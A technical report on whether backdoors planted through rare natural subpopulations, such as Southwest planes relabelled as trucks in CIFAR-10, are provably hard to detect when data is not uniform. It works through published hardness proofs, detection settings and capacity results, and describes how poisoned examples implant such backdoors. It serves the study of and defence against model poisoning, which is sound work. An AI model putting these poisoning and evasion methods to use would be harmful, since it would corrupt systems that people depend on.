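# Are backdoors planted through rare subpopulations provably hard to detect when training data is not uniformly distributed?

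## The question and the terms it needs

A backdoor is a behaviour that an adversary plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only on inputs the adversary has chosen. The model works normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. The trigger can be a mark added to the input or a kind of input that occurs naturally but rarely. A line of research since 2020 has argued that this rarity makes the second kind of backdoor hard to detect. One of the proofs behind that argument assumes that data is uniformly distributed over all possible inputs. Real data is not, so the question is how much of the hardness remains without that assumption.

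Most of the models in question are classifiers. A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, such as a photograph, and returns a label y, such as "truck". Training adjusts f until its outputs match the labels in a training set, which is a list of labelled examples. Statistical theory treats these examples as independent draws from a data distribution, the probability law that generates clean inputs and their labels. A developer sees only draws from this distribution and hopes that a classifier that does well on them will also do well on new ones. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing.

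Poisoning is tampering with the training set. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, let the adversary add examples to a clean set. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, have the adversary pick each existing example with probability ρ and change its input and label. The poisoning rate ρ is the share of the training set that is poisoned. Jagielski and colleagues define the rate relative to the size of the group under attack, so a rate of 1 means as many poisoned examples as the group has natural members. For a group of 100 in a set of 50,000, that is 0.2% of the data.

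The main example in this report comes from *Attack of the Tails* (2020), in which Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues collected photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, labelled them "truck", and slipped them into the training data of a CIFAR-10 classifier. The training was federated, meaning that many users each train on their own data and a server averages the results. CIFAR-10 contains no Southwest planes, so a classifier with this backdoor can recognise ordinary planes and trucks, pass the standard test, and still classify Southwest planes as trucks.

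### Added patterns and natural triggers

The trigger is the property of an input that activates the backdoor. In the older and better-studied case, it is a pattern that the adversary must add to the input to use the backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a US intelligence research programme whose test models had triggers such as a coloured polygon on a traffic sign or a sepia filter over the whole picture.

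The Southwest backdoor needs no added pattern, because the plane itself is the trigger. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, call this a semantic backdoor and give the example of a car's vision system that reads a certain advertisement as a stop sign. The attacker doesn't have to alter anything the system sees after it is deployed. Jagielski and colleagues use "backdoor" only for attacks with added patterns and call attacks on naturally occurring inputs subpopulation attacks, where a subpopulation is a group of similar inputs within the data distribution. The wider sense of "backdoor" covers both.

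Bi and colleagues count an attack as successful if the poisoned model's error on clean data stays close to that of an unpoisoned model and triggered inputs get the adversary's label with probability near 1. Clean error can stay the same when the trigger is an added pattern, but it has to rise a little when the trigger is natural, such as a Southwest plane, because images of those planes are themselves clean data. If the model behaves as before on all other inputs, the rise is at most the probability that a clean draw shows a Southwest plane. This probability is the subpopulation's mass, and rare groups appeal to an adversary because their mass is small.

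Wang and colleagues call a set of labelled examples a p-edge-case set if every input x in it has probability P(x) ≤ p under the data distribution, for some small p above zero. They exclude p = 0 because, they argue, inputs from wholly outside the distribution are easier to spot than inputs from its tail. An edge-case example is therefore natural but improbable, and it can have any label.

### Uniform, non-uniform and long-tailed data

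A distribution is uniform if no region or group is more likely than another of the same size. Over the cube [0,1]ⁿ, the space of all lists of n numbers between 0 and 1, a region's probability mass then equals its volume, so only small regions can be rare. In non-uniform data, large regions can be rare too. For example, pictures of one airline's planes may occupy a large part of the space of possible images but have little mass because few people photograph them.

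A dataset can be uniform across classes but uneven within them. CIFAR-10 has exactly 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes, but some sorts of car or plane are far more common than others. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) models each class as a mixture of subpopulations, each with its own frequency. The mixture is long-tailed when many rare subpopulations together make up a sizeable share of the data. The threshold for "sizeable" is a matter of convention, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) gives 5–10% of the dataset as an example. Some uneven mixtures don't have this smooth tail. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2020) includes a simpler mixture with two levels, where about half the probability mass is in "heavy" groups and the other half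 is in much rarer "light" ones.

Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples. The subpopulation frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the i-th most common group has mass proportional to 1/i. The table compares some of these masses with those of a uniform mixture. It also includes three groups of car pictures that Bagdasaryan and colleagues counted in CIFAR-10. For those three groups, the last column gives the actual count, and the mass is estimated from it. In the other rows, the last column gives the expected count, calculated from the mass.

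| Mixture | Subpopulation | Mass | Examples in 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 50,000 groups | any | 0.002% | 1 |
| Zipf, 50,000 groups | most common | 8.8% | 4,387 |
| Zipf, 50,000 groups | 100th | 0.088% | 44 |
| Zipf, 50,000 groups | 10,000th | 0.00088% | 0.44 |
| Zipf, 50,000 groups | rarest | 0.00018% | 0.09 |
| CIFAR-10 | green cars | 0.06% | 30 |
| CIFAR-10 | cars with racing stripes | 0.042% | 21 |
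| CIFAR-10 | cars by striped walls | 0.024% | 12 |

In the Zipf mixture, groups expected to appear less than once each hold about 21% of the mass. Feldman calculates that around 17% of the training examples will be the only member of their group in the set. As Feldman points out, a lone example does not show whether its group has mass near 1/n, and so will come up again, or is so rare that it hardly matters. Having no examples of a group is no more informative. If CIFAR-10 were a random sample of all small photographs, the absence of Southwest planes would show, with 95% confidence, only that their mass is below about 0.006%.

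### Three places to look for a backdoor

Training-set detection means deciding which training examples the adversary has poisoned, or whether there are any. Model detection means deciding whether a finished model contains a backdoor. Run-time detection means deciding whether the photograph the model is currently processing activates a backdoor. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, makes much the same distinctions.

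Bi and colleagues describe a general method for filtering the training set, which is to score each example, flag every score above a threshold, and drop or downweight the flagged examples. They treat run-time detection as a hypothesis test of whether an input came from the clean distribution or the distribution of triggered inputs, with a cap on the false alarm rate. They warn that triggered inputs may overlap heavily with clean ones. The overlap is greatest with a natural trigger, such as a Southwest plane, because the triggered input is itself a clean input.

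The TrojAI programme concentrated on model detection, because organisations often get finished models from outside suppliers and never see the training data. Its testers built 19,264 models, roughly half of them with backdoors. Reese and colleagues report that false positives were a major problem throughout, because a network that keeps misreading some category may have a backdoor or may just be badly trained. They also found "natural trojans", weaknesses that models pick up without an attacker's help from accidental regularities in the data, such as cows that always stand on grass. A classifier that has never seen Southwest's livery might mistake the plane for a truck even if it has no backdoor. Saying that a model contains a backdoor is therefore a claim about its history as well as its behaviour, but a detector usually has only the behaviour and the weights.

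### What "hard" can mean

In the mildest sense of "hard", the answer can be found, but finding it takes too many samples or queries. A tester who draws random photographs and checks the model's labels will miss a region of mass p with probability (1 − p)ᵐ after m draws. For a 95% chance of hitting the region at least once, m has to be about 3/p. That is 5,000 photographs for a group as common as green cars in CIFAR-10, and three million for a group of mass one in a million. At a mass of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the number exceeds 10³⁰, which makes the method impractical. This calculation applies only to random draws, not to a tester who searches for photographs airline by airline.

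Information-theoretic hardness is more severe because no detector can succeed, however much computing power it has, when the data does not contain the answer. If an honest but careless developer and an adversary would produce exactly the same classifier, nothing in the classifier can reveal which of them made it. When the two possibilities produce similar but not identical data, the usual measure of the difference is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the distance is 0.01, the probability that a test flags poisoned data is at most one percentage point higher than the probability that it flags clean data.

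A problem is computationally hard when the data determines the answer but no efficient algorithm can find it. A model's weights determine its response to every possible image, and therefore whether it ever classifies a plane as a truck. But CIFAR-10's format allows about 10⁷³⁹⁸ different images, too many to test. This alone doesn't prove that the problem is hard, because a better method might not need to test them all. A proof must rule out every efficient method, and it normally relies on an assumption to do so, such as that some well-studied problem has no efficient solution.

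These senses differ in the plane example, where rarity under the data distribution hides the backdoor from random testing but not from inspection of the training set. Suppose Southwest planes have a mass of one in a million, so that random testing of the model needs millions of photographs. To teach the model the backdoor, the adversary adds 100 photographs of these planes to a training set of 50,000. They now make up 0.2% of the set, some 2,000 times their natural share, and anyone who looks through the images labelled "truck" will find them.

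Detection can also be harder in the training set than in the finished model. Suppose the added images are so blurred that an honest labeller might well have labelled them "truck". The training set may then hold no usable evidence of tampering, which makes training-set detection hard in the information-theoretic sense. But a defender with twenty sharp photographs of Southwest planes can run them through the finished model and get "truck" every time, which exposes the behaviour but not who is to blame. A proof that searching the weights is computationally hard also has little bearing on detection at run time. There the adversary's own input supplies the trigger, so the defender doesn't have to search for it, but the input is hard to flag because it is a genuine photograph.

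### What the defender may know

Hardness also depends on whether the defender has the training set, the model's weights, the right to query the model, some trusted clean data, or knowledge of how common each subpopulation is. Published defences assume very different combinations of these. In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026), the defender has no data, only the network's architecture and the raw scores that its final part returns in response to queries. In *STEP* (2026), which studies audio models, the defender gets only one predicted label per query, with no confidence scores. The defender in *ArcGen* (2025) sees class probabilities and knows the overall distribution of the training data, but does not have the training set.

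*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the assumption closest to this question. The defender cannot see the weights but has a few clean samples and knows how often each class of object occurs in the training data. This is realistic because many developers publish class frequencies. However, class frequencies don't show how common a subpopulation is within a class. For example, the share of planes in a dataset does not give the share of Southwest planes. *Fragile Giants* (2024) describes a mixture with this gap, in which the subpopulations are known but their masses are not.

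Detection can depend on whether the defender knows how rare a subpopulation should be. A defender who knows that Southwest planes have a mass of one in a million expects 0.05 of them in 50,000 examples, so 100 is clearly too many. A defender without that knowledge sees another small group, not obviously stranger than the 30 green cars, and may discard honest rare data if the screening is strict.

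### Where the question arose

*Attack of the Tails* (2020), which Wang and colleagues submitted to NeurIPS, contained a proposition about backdoors in very small regions that assumed uniformly distributed data. In the reviews published by NeurIPS, Reviewer 2 asked how strong that assumption was. Reviewer 3 questioned whether the edge-case sets in the experiments, including the planes, had the "exponentially small measure" described in the theory. Neither reviewer disputed the proofs, and both kept their favourable ratings.

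The two doubts are closely related. An exponentially small mass shrinks by a constant factor with each added input dimension, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions. Even if the mass only halved with every hundred dimensions, it would end up below one in a billion. Regions that small are easy to find in a high-dimensional cube, and when data is uniformly distributed, a region's mass is its share of the cube's volume. The mass of a real group depends on how often people photograph its subject, not on the number of pixels. Green cars, for example, make up about one in 1,700 images.

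The published version of Wang and colleagues has "vanishingly small measure" instead, which does not specify a rate. Their direct evidence of rarity comes from comparing handwritten sevens in old Swedish church records with MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. They fitted a probability model to a trained classifier's last-layer outputs and found a far lower estimated density for the Swedish digits than for the MNIST ones. Density at a point indicates how unusual the classifier's outputs are for each digit. They did not estimate the mass of the group, which is a different quantity.

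## The proof for uniform data and what survives without uniformity

Wang and colleagues state two propositions about detecting backdoors, and only the second assumes uniform data. In both, the defender has a finished network f and a reference function g that gives the right output for every input in the cube [0,1]ⁿ. A backdoor is any input on which f and g differ. The networks consist of ReLU units, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. The paper's theorem linking backdoors to adversarial examples concerns how a backdoor gets into a model, not how a defender might find it.

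### Checking every possible input

According to Proposition 1, deciding whether f and g agree on the whole cube is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can do this for every network in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size. The proof shows that a fast check for backdoors would also solve 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true.

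The proof builds f from the formula and sets g to zero everywhere. Each variable has one input coordinate x, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The first layer computes max(2x − 1, 0), which is positive when x is above 1/2, and max(1 − 2x, 0), which is positive when x is below 1/2. A clause's score is the sum of the values for its three literals, capped at 1. The last unit adds up the scores of all m clauses, subtracts m − 1, and replaces a negative result with zero. The output is therefore positive only if the total score is less than 1 below its maximum of m.

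If some choice of true and false satisfies the formula, every clause scores 1 at the matching corner of the cube, and f equals 1 there. Conversely, suppose f is positive at some point that is not a corner. Rounding each coordinate to 0 or 1 never lowers the output, because it raises one of the variable's two values and leaves the other at zero. At the resulting corner, every score is 0 or 1, so a positive output means every clause is true. So f differs from zero somewhere exactly when the formula has a solution. The network is also small enough for the argument to work. According to a copy of the paper in the US National Science Foundation's repository, its depth is constant, its weights are whole numbers no larger than m, and its description grows only polynomially with m.

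This argument uses no data distribution, so it also holds for non-uniform data. The distribution matters only if it rules out some inputs. If only 1,000 inputs can occur, the defender can run the network on all of them. If every small patch of the cube has nonzero probability, the problem stays NP-hard even for a defender who cares only about inputs that can occur, because f is continuous and so if it is positive at one point, it is positive on a patch around that point.

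Proposition 1 has two limits that matter more than uniformity. First, NP-hardness concerns the worst case. It rules out a fast method that works on every network, but a particular backdoored network may still be easy to check, just as solvers settle many large 3-SAT formulas quickly. Second, the proposition requires exact agreement. Every honestly trained classifier gets some image wrong, so all of them have backdoors by this definition. Checking is far easier for a defender who tolerates slight disagreement. If 300 random draws from the data show no disagreement, the defender can say with 95% confidence that f and g disagree on less than 1% of the data, whatever its distribution.

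### A threshold in the wrong place

Proposition 2 brings in rarity. It states that if data is uniform over the cube, one can construct f and g that differ only in a region of exponentially small mass, so that "with high probability, no gradient based technique can find or detect" the difference. Each network is a single ReLU unit that looks only at the average of the n coordinates:

f(x) = max(average − 1, 0)

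g(x) = max(average − 1/2, 0)

The average can't exceed 1, so f is zero on the whole cube. The function g is positive wherever the average exceeds 1/2, and it reaches 1/2 at the corner where all coordinates are 1. Here the suspect network f is flat and the reference g has the bump, but the names can be swapped because disagreement is symmetric.

Under the uniform distribution, the region where the average is at least 1/2 has mass exactly 1/2 in every dimension. Replacing each coordinate x with 1 − x leaves the distribution unchanged and turns an average above 1/2 into one below it, so the two sides are equally likely. The proof incorrectly uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound this mass by e^(−n/2).

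By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of n independent quantities between 0 and 1 exceeds its expected value by t or more with probability at most exp(−2nt²). The mistake is setting t = 1/2, which gives e^(−n/2) but would be right for a threshold of 1/2 only if the expected average were 0. The expected average is 1/2, so t = 0 and the inequality gives only the trivial bound of 1.

The July 2020 preprint contains this error in both the main-text sketch and the full proof in the appendix. The National Science Foundation's copy also uses Hoeffding's inequality, though most of its formulas are missing. The conference version leaves the proof to a supplement, so its main text gives no threshold. Its weaker wording, "vanishingly small", would still be false for a threshold of 1/2, because the mass there doesn't shrink. None of the published NeurIPS reviews mentions the problem, and the meta-review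 calls the paper technically sound.

A threshold of 3/4 fixes the problem. Then g becomes max(average − 3/4, 0), t becomes 1/4, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the region's mass by exp(−n/8). This bound is about 4 in a million for n = 100 and about 10⁻⁴³ for n = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST digit. The two functions still differ at the all-ones corner, now by 1/4. Chernoff's sharper bound puts the mass for n = 100 below 2 in 10¹⁸.

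The original threshold has to change, even though a classifier returns labels, not numbers. If the classifier answered "truck" only when g exceeded 1/4, the label would change only where the average exceeded 3/4, which is rare. But g would still slope upwards over half the cube, and a gradient search that started anywhere in that half would climb to the backdoor.

### Low density and small mass

Wang and colleagues define edge-case examples by a low value of P(x) at each input. Proposition 2 doesn't fit that definition because it requires a region of small probability mass. Uniform data on the cube has density 1 everywhere, so the all-ones corner is no less typical than any other point. If P(x) instead means the probability of drawing exactly x, it is zero for every input and still doesn't distinguish the corner.

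A region of low density can hold almost all of the probability mass. For example, if 784 independent coordinates each follow the standard normal distribution, the density is highest at the centre, yet the ball that reaches halfway from the centre to a typical draw has mass below 10⁻¹⁰⁸. At a typical draw, the density is around 10⁻¹⁷⁰ of its peak. A tester who samples at random will therefore see almost nothing but points that are "improbable" by the standard of density.

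Density also depends on units. Storing pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 divides the density of a 784-pixel image by more than 10¹⁸⁸⁶ but does not change the probability mass of any group of images. A cut-off for "low density" therefore means little without a fixed scale and a baseline. Reviewer 2 raised a related doubt in the NeurIPS reviews, asking whether essentially any set of images from outside MNIST would look as improbable as the Swedish digits did.

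### How long random testing takes

A region's mass determines how many random tests it will probably take to hit it. If the region has mass p, the chance that m independent tests all miss it is (1 − p)ᵐ. For small p this is close to e^(−pm), and since e⁻³ is about 0.05, a 95% chance of a hit takes about 3/p tests.

A test set of 10,000 images has a 37% chance of entirely missing a region of mass 0.01%. The chance rises to 90% for a mass of 0.001% and 99% for 0.0001%. The table's last column gives the number of tests needed for a 95% chance of at least one hit if the mass equals the Hoeffding bound. More tests are needed in practice because the true mass is smaller than the bound.

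| Coordinates | Mass above 1/2 | Bound on mass above 3/4 | Tests needed to hit the region above 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1/2 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 800,000 |
| 784 (MNIST digit) | 1/2 | 3 × 10⁻⁴³ | 10⁴³ |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10 image) | 1/2 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶⁷ | 2 × 10¹⁶⁷ |

With the preprint's threshold of 1/2, five tests would be enough.

Even after a test input lands in the backdoor region, the tester still has to notice that the output is wrong and have a reason to suspect more than an ordinary mistake. The CIFAR-10 network that Wang and colleagues started from had a test accuracy of 77.68%, or about 2,230 errors on 10,000 images. One more error, on an image in the backdoor region, would not stand out. So 3/p tests are enough only if the reference is reliable and the model otherwise makes no mistakes.

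### Independent coordinates and linked ones

How much of the repaired proposition depends on uniformity? The answers that follow are elementary derivations, not published theorems.

Hoeffding's inequality requires the coordinates to be independent and to lie between 0 and 1, but they don't have to be uniform or even have the same distribution. If their expected average is μ, a threshold of μ + 1/4 gives the same bound, exp(−n/8). For example, Wang and colleagues use 0.1307 as the mean pixel value of their digit images, which would put the threshold at about 0.38. If μ is above 3/4, the threshold would exceed 1, so no input could reach it, but the same bound holds for the probability that the average is below μ − 1/4.

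The threshold has to move with the mean. If independent coordinates had an expected average of 0.9 and the threshold stayed at 3/4, nearly all the data would lie in the region that is meant to be rare.

The independence assumption is much harder to drop. If the first coordinate is uniform and all the others are copies of it, every image is a single shade of grey. The average equals that shade, so it exceeds 3/4 with probability 1/4 regardless of the number of pixels.

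Real images lie between these extremes. If a picture consists of four quadrants, each a single random shade, the region with average brightness above 3/4 has a mass of exactly 1/24, or about 4%. For a 784-pixel picture made of 49 such blocks, Hoeffding's inequality gives at most 0.2%, compared with 10⁻⁴³ for independent pixels. The bound depends on the number of independent parts rather than the number of pixels. In handwritten digits, a thick pen brightens many pixels together, so the share of images with an average above 0.38 depends mostly on how many people write with thick pens.

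Rare regions still exist when the coordinates are strongly dependent. In the flat grey example, a threshold of 0.999999 gives a region of mass one in a million. But the function max(average − 0.999999, 0) never exceeds one in a million, so the backdoor has almost no effect on the output unless the network multiplies it by a very large weight. A region of mass 10⁻⁴³ would need a weight of around 10⁴³, but the largest number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about 3 × 10³⁸. With independent coordinates, the region is exponentially rare and the output still changes by 1/4 without large weights.

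### Carrying the region over to other distributions

For any distribution with a density, a change of coordinates can restore independence. The first new coordinate is the percentile of the input's first coordinate, as a number from 0 to 1. The second is the percentile of the input's second coordinate among inputs that have the same first coordinate, the third is the percentile of its third coordinate among inputs that share the first two, and so on. The resulting n numbers are independent and uniform, however strongly the original coordinates depended on each other.

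If T denotes this map, the inputs x for which the average of T(x) is at least 3/4 form a region in the original space. The mass of this region under the original distribution equals that of the repaired region under the uniform distribution, so it is again at most exp(−n/8). Every distribution with a density therefore has a region exactly as rare as the one in Proposition 2.

However, the network now has to compute T before it takes the average, which for photographs requires the distribution of each pixel given all the earlier ones. A ReLU network can usually only approximate such a map. If its estimate of the average percentile is never off by more than 1/8, raising the threshold to 7/8 keeps the bound. If we know only that the approximate map's output is within a total variation distance of 0.01 of the uniform distribution, the region's mass could be as large as about 1%. Proving that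 the mass is exponentially small from a total variation bound requires that bound to be exponentially small too.

Normalizing flows are neural networks trained to turn a simple distribution into a complicated one, or the reverse, so they are natural candidates for computing T. But Hickling and Prangle (2025) argue in *Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows* that neural networks are hard to optimise when their inputs are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. Sums of money are often heavy-tailed, but pixel values can't be because they have a fixed range. A proof for all non-uniform data would therefore have to bound the size of the network that computes T, which Proposition 2 does not do.

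### A version for every distribution

A different single-unit network works without T. The cube has 2ⁿ corners, where every coordinate is 0 or 1. For a corner s, let D(x) be the sum of the distances |xᵢ − sᵢ| over all n coordinates. The function max(1/2 − D(x), 0) is zero except close to s, and it rises to 1/2 at s. Inside the cube, each distance is either xᵢ or 1 − xᵢ, so a single ReLU unit with weights of 1 and −1 can compute this function.

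Any two corners are at least 1 apart, so no input can be within a distance of 1/2 of both. The 2ⁿ regions around the corners therefore don't overlap, and their masses add up to at most 1. So for any distribution on the cube, at least one region has a mass of at most 2⁻ⁿ. Most of the others are nearly as rare, since fewer than one in a thousand can have a mass above 1,000 × 2⁻ⁿ, which is about 10⁻²⁷ for n = 100. Someone who picks a corner at random, without knowing anything about the data, will almost certainly get a region this rare.

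So the region's mass can be exponentially small even when the data is not uniform or continuous and its coordinates are not independent. Uniformity ensures that the mass is not zero. A random corner of the cube is an image in which every pixel is randomly pure black or pure white, like static on an old television. Real photographs never look like that, so for them the region's mass is zero or effectively zero. Wang and colleagues' definition of edge cases excludes inputs of probability zero. But under the uniform distribution, every image is static of some kind, and there is no longer a distinction between a rare natural input and an impossible one.

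Once the region has to contain inputs that occur, the distribution limits how rare it can be, because the region has at least the mass of the least likely of those inputs. With only ten possible inputs, all equally likely, its mass is at least 10%. With 1,000 equally likely inputs, about 9,900 random tests give a 95% chance of trying every one, which would expose any backdoor to a defender who knows the right answers.

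Subpopulations raise the same difficulty on a larger scale, because their probability mass doesn't shrink as the number of pixels grows. In an archive of ten trillion photographs, a kind of picture that appears only once makes up 10⁻¹³ of the total, about thirty orders of magnitude above the bound for the repaired region at n = 784. Natural subpopulations can still be rare enough for a test set of 10,000 images to miss, but their rarity doesn't come from the geometry of a high-dimensional cube.

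### What gradients and weights reveal

The gradient of a network at an input is the list of rates at which the output changes as each coordinate changes. Many searches for backdoors start from some input and follow the gradient uphill. In the repaired example, f and g have the same value and zero gradient everywhere outside the region, so a search that starts there does not move. If a search starts from m random draws, the probability that any of them lands inside the region is at most m × exp(−n/8).

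The proof therefore covers searches that start from random data and look only at the network's output and its gradient. It doesn't cover searches that start from chosen inputs. An all-white image is an obvious choice, and it is the all-ones corner. The two functions differ by 1/4 there, so a single query is enough to tell them apart.

Choosing the corner at random closes this gap. Suppose a tester may query any points in the cube, in any order, and sees the output and gradient each time. Until a query lands in the region, every answer is zero, so the tester learns only where the region isn't. Each query can rule out at most one corner, so the probability of success after m queries is at most m/2ⁿ. This bound covers every method that relies only on such queries, and it doesn't require uniform data because it doesn't involve a data distribution. This claim about gradients is therefore stronger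 than the one in Proposition 2.

The hardness proof fails once the defender can look inside the network. Before the ReLU replaces negative values with zero, the unit's weighted sum has the same gradient everywhere, and following it leads to the hidden corner. The defender can also read the corner directly from the weights, since a weight of 1 means that the corner's coordinate is 1 and a weight of −1 means that it is 0. In the repaired version of Wang and colleagues' example, adding up the weights and subtracting the threshold gives 1 − 3/4 = 1/4, the largest value the unit can reach on the cube. Because this value is positive, the unit is not the zero function. These techniques use gradients or weights and find the backdoor immediately, so the proposition's wording ("no gradient based technique") is too broad for a defender who has the model.

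The networks in Proposition 1 do better on this point. They too are zero outside the region where they disagree with g, which lies within the half-size cubes around the satisfying corners. If the formula has exactly one solution, the region's mass under uniform data is at most 2⁻ⁿ. A defender who reads the weights recovers only the formula, which may be hard to solve. But this hardness is still worst-case, so nothing guarantees that an adversary can produce formulas that are hard to solve. Cryptography relies on problems believed to be hard for typical, randomly generated instances. Under such an assumption, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors* (2022) constructs models whose backdoors no efficient test can detect, even with the complete network and its training data.

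Uniformity can also help the defender. For uniformly distributed inputs, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) gives a defence for polynomial-size decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of simple questions. Without uniformity, we can therefore lose a proof that backdoors are detectable as well as a proof that they are hard to detect.

### A result about models, not training sets

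Both propositions concern a finished model whose weights are set by hand, without a training set. Wang and colleagues say that their results hold for "any model poisoning setting", in which an attacker can submit any weights. Their proofs don't address whether training on poisoned examples would ever produce such a network.

If the adversary did have to teach the repaired backdoor through data, rarity would make the poisoned examples easier to detect, as with the Southwest planes. Suppose each input has 100 coordinates, and 100 of the 50,000 training inputs are poisoned examples whose coordinates average above 3/4. Clean uniform data would contain fewer than 0.2 such inputs in expectation, so a defender who sorts the training set by average will find the poisoned examples at the top. At run time, the same threshold would flag every input that activates the backdoor and fewer than 4 in a million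 clean ones.

This defender has to know that the average matters, but when the corner is random, a defender can find the poisoned inputs without knowing that. If distance is the sum of the absolute differences over all coordinates, every poisoned input lies within 1/2 of the same corner, so any two of them are less than 1 apart. Two clean uniform inputs with 100 coordinates are typically about 33 apart. A defender who measures the distance from each input to its nearest neighbour will therefore see the poisoned cluster without knowing which corner it surrounds.

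That test works because uniform data in high dimensions has no tight clusters of its own. Real data has many, such as digits in the same handwriting, so a small cluster there is not evidence of tampering. Dropping the uniform assumption can therefore make poisoned examples harder to find in the training set.

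## What a model needs in order to store a backdoor in a rare region

An adversary who can't set a network's weights by hand has to rely on training to produce the backdoor. The trained model must give the adversary's label to triggered inputs and still classify ordinary inputs correctly, so it needs spare flexibility after fitting the clean data. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, define a measure of this spare flexibility and prove that a backdoor attack is possible exactly when the model has some.

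### Memorization capacity

Manoj and Blum consider two labels, +1 and −1, and a class of classifiers that includes a perfect one, h*. The learner picks any classifier in the class that makes the fewest errors on the training set. The adversary takes examples with one label, adds a trigger that doesn't change their true label, and gives them the other label. If some classifier in the class fits all the clean and poisoned examples, the attack succeeds, meaning that the learner's classifier gives the adversary's label to nearly all new triggered inputs, however many clean examples there are.

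The memorization capacity of the class is the largest number k of separate, non-empty sets of inputs that its classifiers can label arbitrarily without changing their answers on clean data. For each of the 2ᵏ ways to assign +1 or −1 to the sets, the class must contain a classifier that gives every set its assigned label and agrees with h* on a clean draw with probability 1. Each set must therefore have zero mass under the clean distribution, because some assignment contradicts the label h* gives to any input in the set.

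If the capacity is zero, no attack meets the definition of success. If it is at least 1, counting only sets of inputs that a permitted trigger can produce, a successful attack exists and needs on the order of (V + ln(1/δ))/ε poisoned examples. Here ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, δ is the probability that the whole attack fails, and V is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. This number of poisoned examples doesn't grow with the clean set, so the poisoning rate can be tiny when the training set is large.

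The capacity depends on the data distribution only through which sets have zero mass. It would stay the same if some subpopulations became a thousand times rarer and others more common, as long as none disappeared. The theorem therefore holds for long-tailed data as well as uniform data.

Read strictly, Manoj and Blum's zero-mass requirement excludes rare groups, whose mass is small but not zero. They require zero mass because their attack has to work no matter how many clean examples the training data contains. With enough clean examples, some would be correctly labelled Southwest planes, which would contradict the poisoned ones.

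A short calculation, which is not in their paper, extends Manoj and Blum's argument to rare groups. If a group has a mass of one in a million, there is a 95% chance that 50,000 clean examples include none from it. In that case, the clean examples are distributed exactly as they would be if the group did not exist, so the argument applies. A hypothesis class that can change its answer on that group alone will then learn the backdoor from enough poisoned examples. For a group as common as green cars in CIFAR-10, the probability that the clean examples include none is about 10⁻¹³.

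### Data that leaves some directions unused

Manoj and Blum's main example is a linear classifier, which labels an input x by the sign of a weighted sum w·x. The clean data lies in an s-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space, with s < d, and the trigger adds a vector η perpendicular to that subspace. Adding a multiple of η to the weights doesn't change the sum for clean inputs, because η·x = 0 for all of them. For triggered inputs, it shifts the sum by a fixed amount, and a large enough shift determines the label.

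For example, let the clean inputs be (x, 0), with x between 1 and 5 or between −5 and −1, and let the label be the sign of x. The weights (1, 0) classify them perfectly. If the trigger adds 0.1 to the second coordinate and the adversary wants the label +1, the adversary can use the weights (1, 100). The weighted sum is still x for a clean input, but it is x + 10 for a triggered one, which is always positive.

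Each unused perpendicular direction can hold its own trigger, so the capacity is at least d − s triggers. If d is large compared with s·ln(s)/γ², where γ is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest clean input, a random direction works with high probability, so the adversary may not need to know the subspace.

This backdoor is easy to store, but its poisoned examples are also easy to find. Any training example with a nonzero second coordinate must be poisoned, and a defender with a few clean examples could notice the pattern. Manoj and Blum also describe a test for a defender who knows γ but not the subspace. The defender requires w·x to be at least 1 for one label and at most −1 for the other. If the trigger is no longer than γ, it has to raise w·x by at least 2, which takes weights of length at least 2/γ. Fitting clean data takes only 1/γ. In the example, fitting the clean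 data takes weights of length 1, and fitting the poisoned set takes at least 20. If the defender caps the length at 1/γ, no allowed classifier fits a sufficiently poisoned set.

### Classes with no spare capacity

Manoj and Blum prove that linear classifiers with boundaries through the origin have no spare capacity when the data covers a solid convex region, such as a disc. The data need not be uniform, as long as every part of the region with positive volume has positive probability. Any change to the boundary then mislabels a set of points with positive probability.

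The region that a backdoor relabels can have very little probability mass if the data is uneven. On a disc, turning the boundary by 18° changes the label in two opposite wedges that make up 10% of the area. With uniform data, the new boundary would mislabel about 5,000 of 50,000 clean examples. If the wedges had a mass of only one in a million, there would be a 95% chance that it mislabeled none. The capacity is zero in both cases, but in practice the model can store the backdoor only when the data is uneven.

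Capacity can be above zero even when the data is uniform. Suppose inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the true label switches s times along the interval, and the learner's class allows up to d switches. Changing the label at a single point takes two switches, so the capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down. For example, if the true label switches once and the class allows 11 switches, the learner can memorize five points.

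Experiments with neural networks are consistent with this. In *Attack of the Tails*, the Southwest backdoor was easier to insert into a widened version of the CIFAR-10 network and harder to insert into one half as wide. *Attack of the Tails* also reports that smaller networks did worse on the main task, so a defender who removes spare capacity loses performance on that task.

### Filtering poisoned examples and learning despite them

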